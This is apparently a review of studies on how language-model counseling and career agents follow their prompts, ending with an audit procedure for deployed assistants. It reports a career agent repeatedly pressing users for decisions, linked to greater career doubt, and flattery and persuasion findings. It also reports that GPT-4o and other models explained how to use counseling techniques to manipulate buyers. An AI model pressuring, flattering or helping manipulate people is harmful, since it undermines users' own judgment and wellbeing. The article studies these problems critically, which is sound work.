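Daily surveys showed benefits for both groups. At the end of the larger study, however, people who had talked with the agent were slightly less settled than those who had filled in the form. They had explored their choices in less depth (a standardized difference of −0.08), were less committed to them (−0.05 to −0.07), had a weaker sense of purpose (−0.08) and had more doubts about their careers (+0.04). They were also more flexible about careers (+0.06), and a month later they were considering a wider range of them (+0.13). These differences are small, but most were contrary to the program's aim of helping people commit to a path.

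The transcripts suggest a possible cause. The script required the agent to get a decision at each step, which meant about ten per participant in the second study. When people declined to choose, the agent almost always asked again. One participant, given a choice between asking for advice and applying widely, wanted to do both. The agent praised the idea and asked which the participant would realistically try first. The participant guessed asking for advice, perhaps the following week.

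Participants received demands to decide about 175 times. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, and coders rated the certainty of its wording at 3.82 out of 5 on average, compared with about 4.3 for other commitments. Participants who received more of these demands also reported more career doubt after the program, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and doubt before the program. The standardized association was 0.25 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36) among 107 people.

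The association between doubt and the agent's demands to decide was the only one of 32 that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, one or two of 32 tests would pass the usual threshold by chance even if there were no real effects. The researchers emphasize the agent's habit of asking again, but the association is with all demands to decide. Repeated demands alone had a weaker association with doubt (0.12), which was not statistically significant.

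Indecision could also explain the result. An undecided person might hesitate, receive more demands because of it, and end the program in doubt even if the demands did no harm. Accounting for earlier doubt only partly solves this problem. In the smaller first study, the association was 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance. Before looking at the final survey, the researchers also predicted that people who received more demands would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers call decision pressure the best-supported explanation in their data, but they do not call it the cause.

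Praise had no detectable link to any outcome, even though the share of messages containing it ranged from 24 to 73 percent across participants. This is reassuring after the sycophancy experiments in which flattery made people surer they were right, but it is not conclusive. No participant had an agent that never praised. The day-by-day tests could have missed effects below about 0.10, and most of the trial's differences were smaller than that. The coders also did not judge whether the agent had endorsed a bad plan, because they could not know which plans were bad.

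The careers service's instruction to "End with a plan the user chose" gives the assistant a reason to keep pushing until there is a plan to record. Nepal and colleagues suggest asking for each decision once, accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praising an option in the same message that asks the user to choose. Nobody has yet tested whether an assistant with these rules leaves people less doubtful.

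### Why a counseling manner seemed to hold

The same model, GPT-4o, appears to have done much better as a counselor for smokers. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, tested it with 106 people. In motivational interviewing, a counselor helps clients find their own reasons to change, mainly through open questions and reflections, which restate or interpret what the client said. By the team's scoring, 98 percent of the chatbot's utterances were consistent with the method, compared with 92 percent in good human demonstrations and 48 percent in poor ones.

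The team's process for writing the prompt probably helped. They started with three lines telling the model to use its interviewing skills. Engineers and experienced clinicians then read its conversations with a simulated smoker and with colleagues playing smokers, and revised the prompt whenever they saw a problem. With early versions of the prompt, the model talked too much, made assumptions about how much the client smoked, and hurried into planning.

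The final prompt describes much of the desired manner as behavior a reader can look for. The counselor must not talk more than the client or give advice without permission. Before planning, it must ask whether the client wants to discuss anything else, then summarize the conversation and ask permission to continue. If the client hesitates, it should go back to exploring reasons, whereas the career agent usually repeated its question. A second copy of GPT-4o also checked each reply for encouragement to smoke or self-harm and could make the counselor rewrite it.

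The rating standard matters at least as much as the prompt. Raters of motivational interviewing give credit for questions, reflections and affirmations. The career agent restated or interpreted what people said in 84 percent of its messages, asked open questions in 79 percent and praised in half. A rater could well find those transcripts largely consistent with motivational interviewing, even though the agent hardly ever challenged anyone. The smoking study therefore shows that GPT-4o can keep to a manner close to its usual one, but gives little reason to expect that it can keep to one that goes against its usual behavior.

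The model also had a well-documented method to draw on, motivational interviewing, whereas no comparable literature explains what one careers service means by "challenge gently". In *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (Kong and Moon, 2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 95 percent of 22 test questions about motivational interviewing. But knowing the method did not guarantee good judgment about its use. When Kong and Moon asked for help using it to sell diamonds or phones, which the method's founders consider unethical, GPT-4o and the other four models explained how.

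The scores also call for caution because GPT-4o classified the utterances of a counselor that was itself GPT-4o. Four people checked the classifications on ten transcripts, with a respectable overall kappa of 0.68. But the scoring counted every question as consistent with the counseling method, while the official standard counts only open ones. Ali and colleagues say closed questions were rare, so this probably changed little. A score of 98 percent also does not show whether the counselor asked a question at the right moment.

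The smokers' confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10 a week after the conversation, but their readiness to quit hardly changed. There was no control group, and the team had selected mostly people with low confidence from a larger group of 159. People who give an unusually low rating on one day tend to give a higher one the next time, with or without help. In the career trial, the daily improvements would have looked like a success for the agent if there had been no comparison with the people who filled in the form.

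### Trained raters and fixed clients

*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these doubts. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist trained in an established scoring system and scored transcripts without knowing who had written the counselor's lines. The team first tested ten models on 96 transcripts it had written or adapted, then tested the best three on 34 real sessions with patients who used alcohol, tobacco or other drugs.

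All three models reached the standard for good competence on the real sessions. At least 96 percent of their reflections were complex, which means they added meaning to what the client said, compared with 39 percent of those by the psychiatrist who had conducted the sessions. The models' typical replies were also much longer, at 27 to 46 words compared with the psychiatrist's 7. When one client described his father drinking liquor straight in the morning, the psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?", while the models interpreted the experience in a sentence or two.

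Jha and colleagues warn that their scoring may favor the models unfairly. It gives credit for a complex reflection but none for a simple "yeah", even though "yeah" can be the most helpful reply. The clients' words were also fixed in advance, and the model's input at each turn contained the psychiatrist's earlier replies instead of its own. The test therefore cannot show whether a real client would tire of hearing every remark interpreted.

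Whole conversations may well be harder than single replies. Jha and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, held 45-minute conversations with actors playing patients. Its two overall scores were 2.5 and 2.7, below the thresholds of 3 and 3.5 for fair competence. The prompt, the model and the scoring could all have contributed to the difference, but the low scores are a good reason to test whole conversations before relying on results for single replies.

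### Who has to sort out misunderstandings

Logs of ordinary use record conversations in which no researcher set the task. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh and colleagues labeled grounding acts in conversations from two chat services that used OpenAI models. They compared these conversations with an older collection in which a person played the assistant.

The finding that models clarify three times less often than people is based on comparing models with users. Models clarified something in 2 percent of their messages and users in 6 percent, but people who played assistants also did so in only 2 percent. A clearer difference is that models gave users more than they had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of replies, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. Users corrected the models in 18 percent of their messages but corrected human assistants in only 3 percent. Some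 of this gap must come from the tasks, which differed between the collections.

Corrections also tended to cluster. In one of the logs, 12 percent of users' first responses corrected the model or rephrased the request, and after one such message the chance of another rose to 30 percent. Shaikh and colleagues interpret this as early failures leading to later ones, though difficult requests would produce the same pattern. Either way, a developer can easily count such messages and start by reading the conversations that contain them.

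By its own account, Meituan trains its customer-service models with example dialogues, DPO and reinforcement learning, and collects failures from use for the next round of training. By its figures, DPO raised the share of problem cases that the model handled correctly from 66 to 100 percent for wrong solutions and from 85 to 97.5 percent for invented information, but only from 35 to 41 percent for failures to clarify what the customer wanted. Meituan also reports that a customer satisfaction measure rose from 27 to 53 percent, but does not explain what the measure is. All these numbers are weak evidence of how well the system works because they come from its developer. The uneven improvement is more informative, because a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its difficulty with clarifying questions.

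### An audit for a deployed assistant

A careers service could audit its own assistant using the assistant's transcripts, its system prompt and a short user survey. The procedure below follows the career audit, with some changes to avoid its weaknesses.

1. Split the prompt into separate rules and write down what would count as following or breaking each one. Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one phrase of praise per message. For "challenge gently", coders could first record whether a message raises a new doubt and then judge how kindly it does so. They should also note when a challenge would have been appropriate. A nurse who has just described a death on the ward does not need one, so the share of all messages is a poor measure of whether the assistant follows this rule.

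2. Draw a random sample of whole conversations, including long ones, since the two-sentence limit weakened after the fifteenth turn. Rare behavior needs a large sample. If coders find no challenges in n unrelated messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A hundred messages without a challenge leave 3 percent possible, and 300 leave 1 percent. Messages in one conversation resemble each other, so the real sample should be larger than this suggests.

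3. Have two people code the same messages without seeing each other's labels or knowing how the users fared. Calculate kappa for each rule separately, because good agreement on sentence length says nothing about agreement on gentleness. Where kappa is low, check whether the behavior is merely rare or the coders understand the rule differently. If they understand it differently, rewrite the definition and have them code new messages.

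4. If a language model will code the remaining conversations, test it on messages it has not seen and count what it misses. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of agents for older adults' care, human annotators found 30 turns in which the agent had drifted from its program. The model found only 15 of them, though it raised no false alarms. The corrected rate is the observed rate times the share of the model's labels that are right, divided by the share of real cases it finds. Here that means doubling the model's count, and with only 30 cases the correction is itself rough.

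5. Compare the results with what happened to users. Survey them before the conversation, afterward and some weeks later, and choose a few comparisons in advance. To learn whether demands to decide cause doubt, the service should randomly give some users an assistant that asks once and others an assistant that asks again. A third group could fill in a plain form, which costs almost nothing and shows whether the assistant helps at all.

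The service should repeat the audit whenever it changes the prompt or its provider changes the model, because versions of a model with the same name can behave differently. In the persuasion experiments, two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved people's opinions and by 12.5 points in the share of their claims that were accurate.
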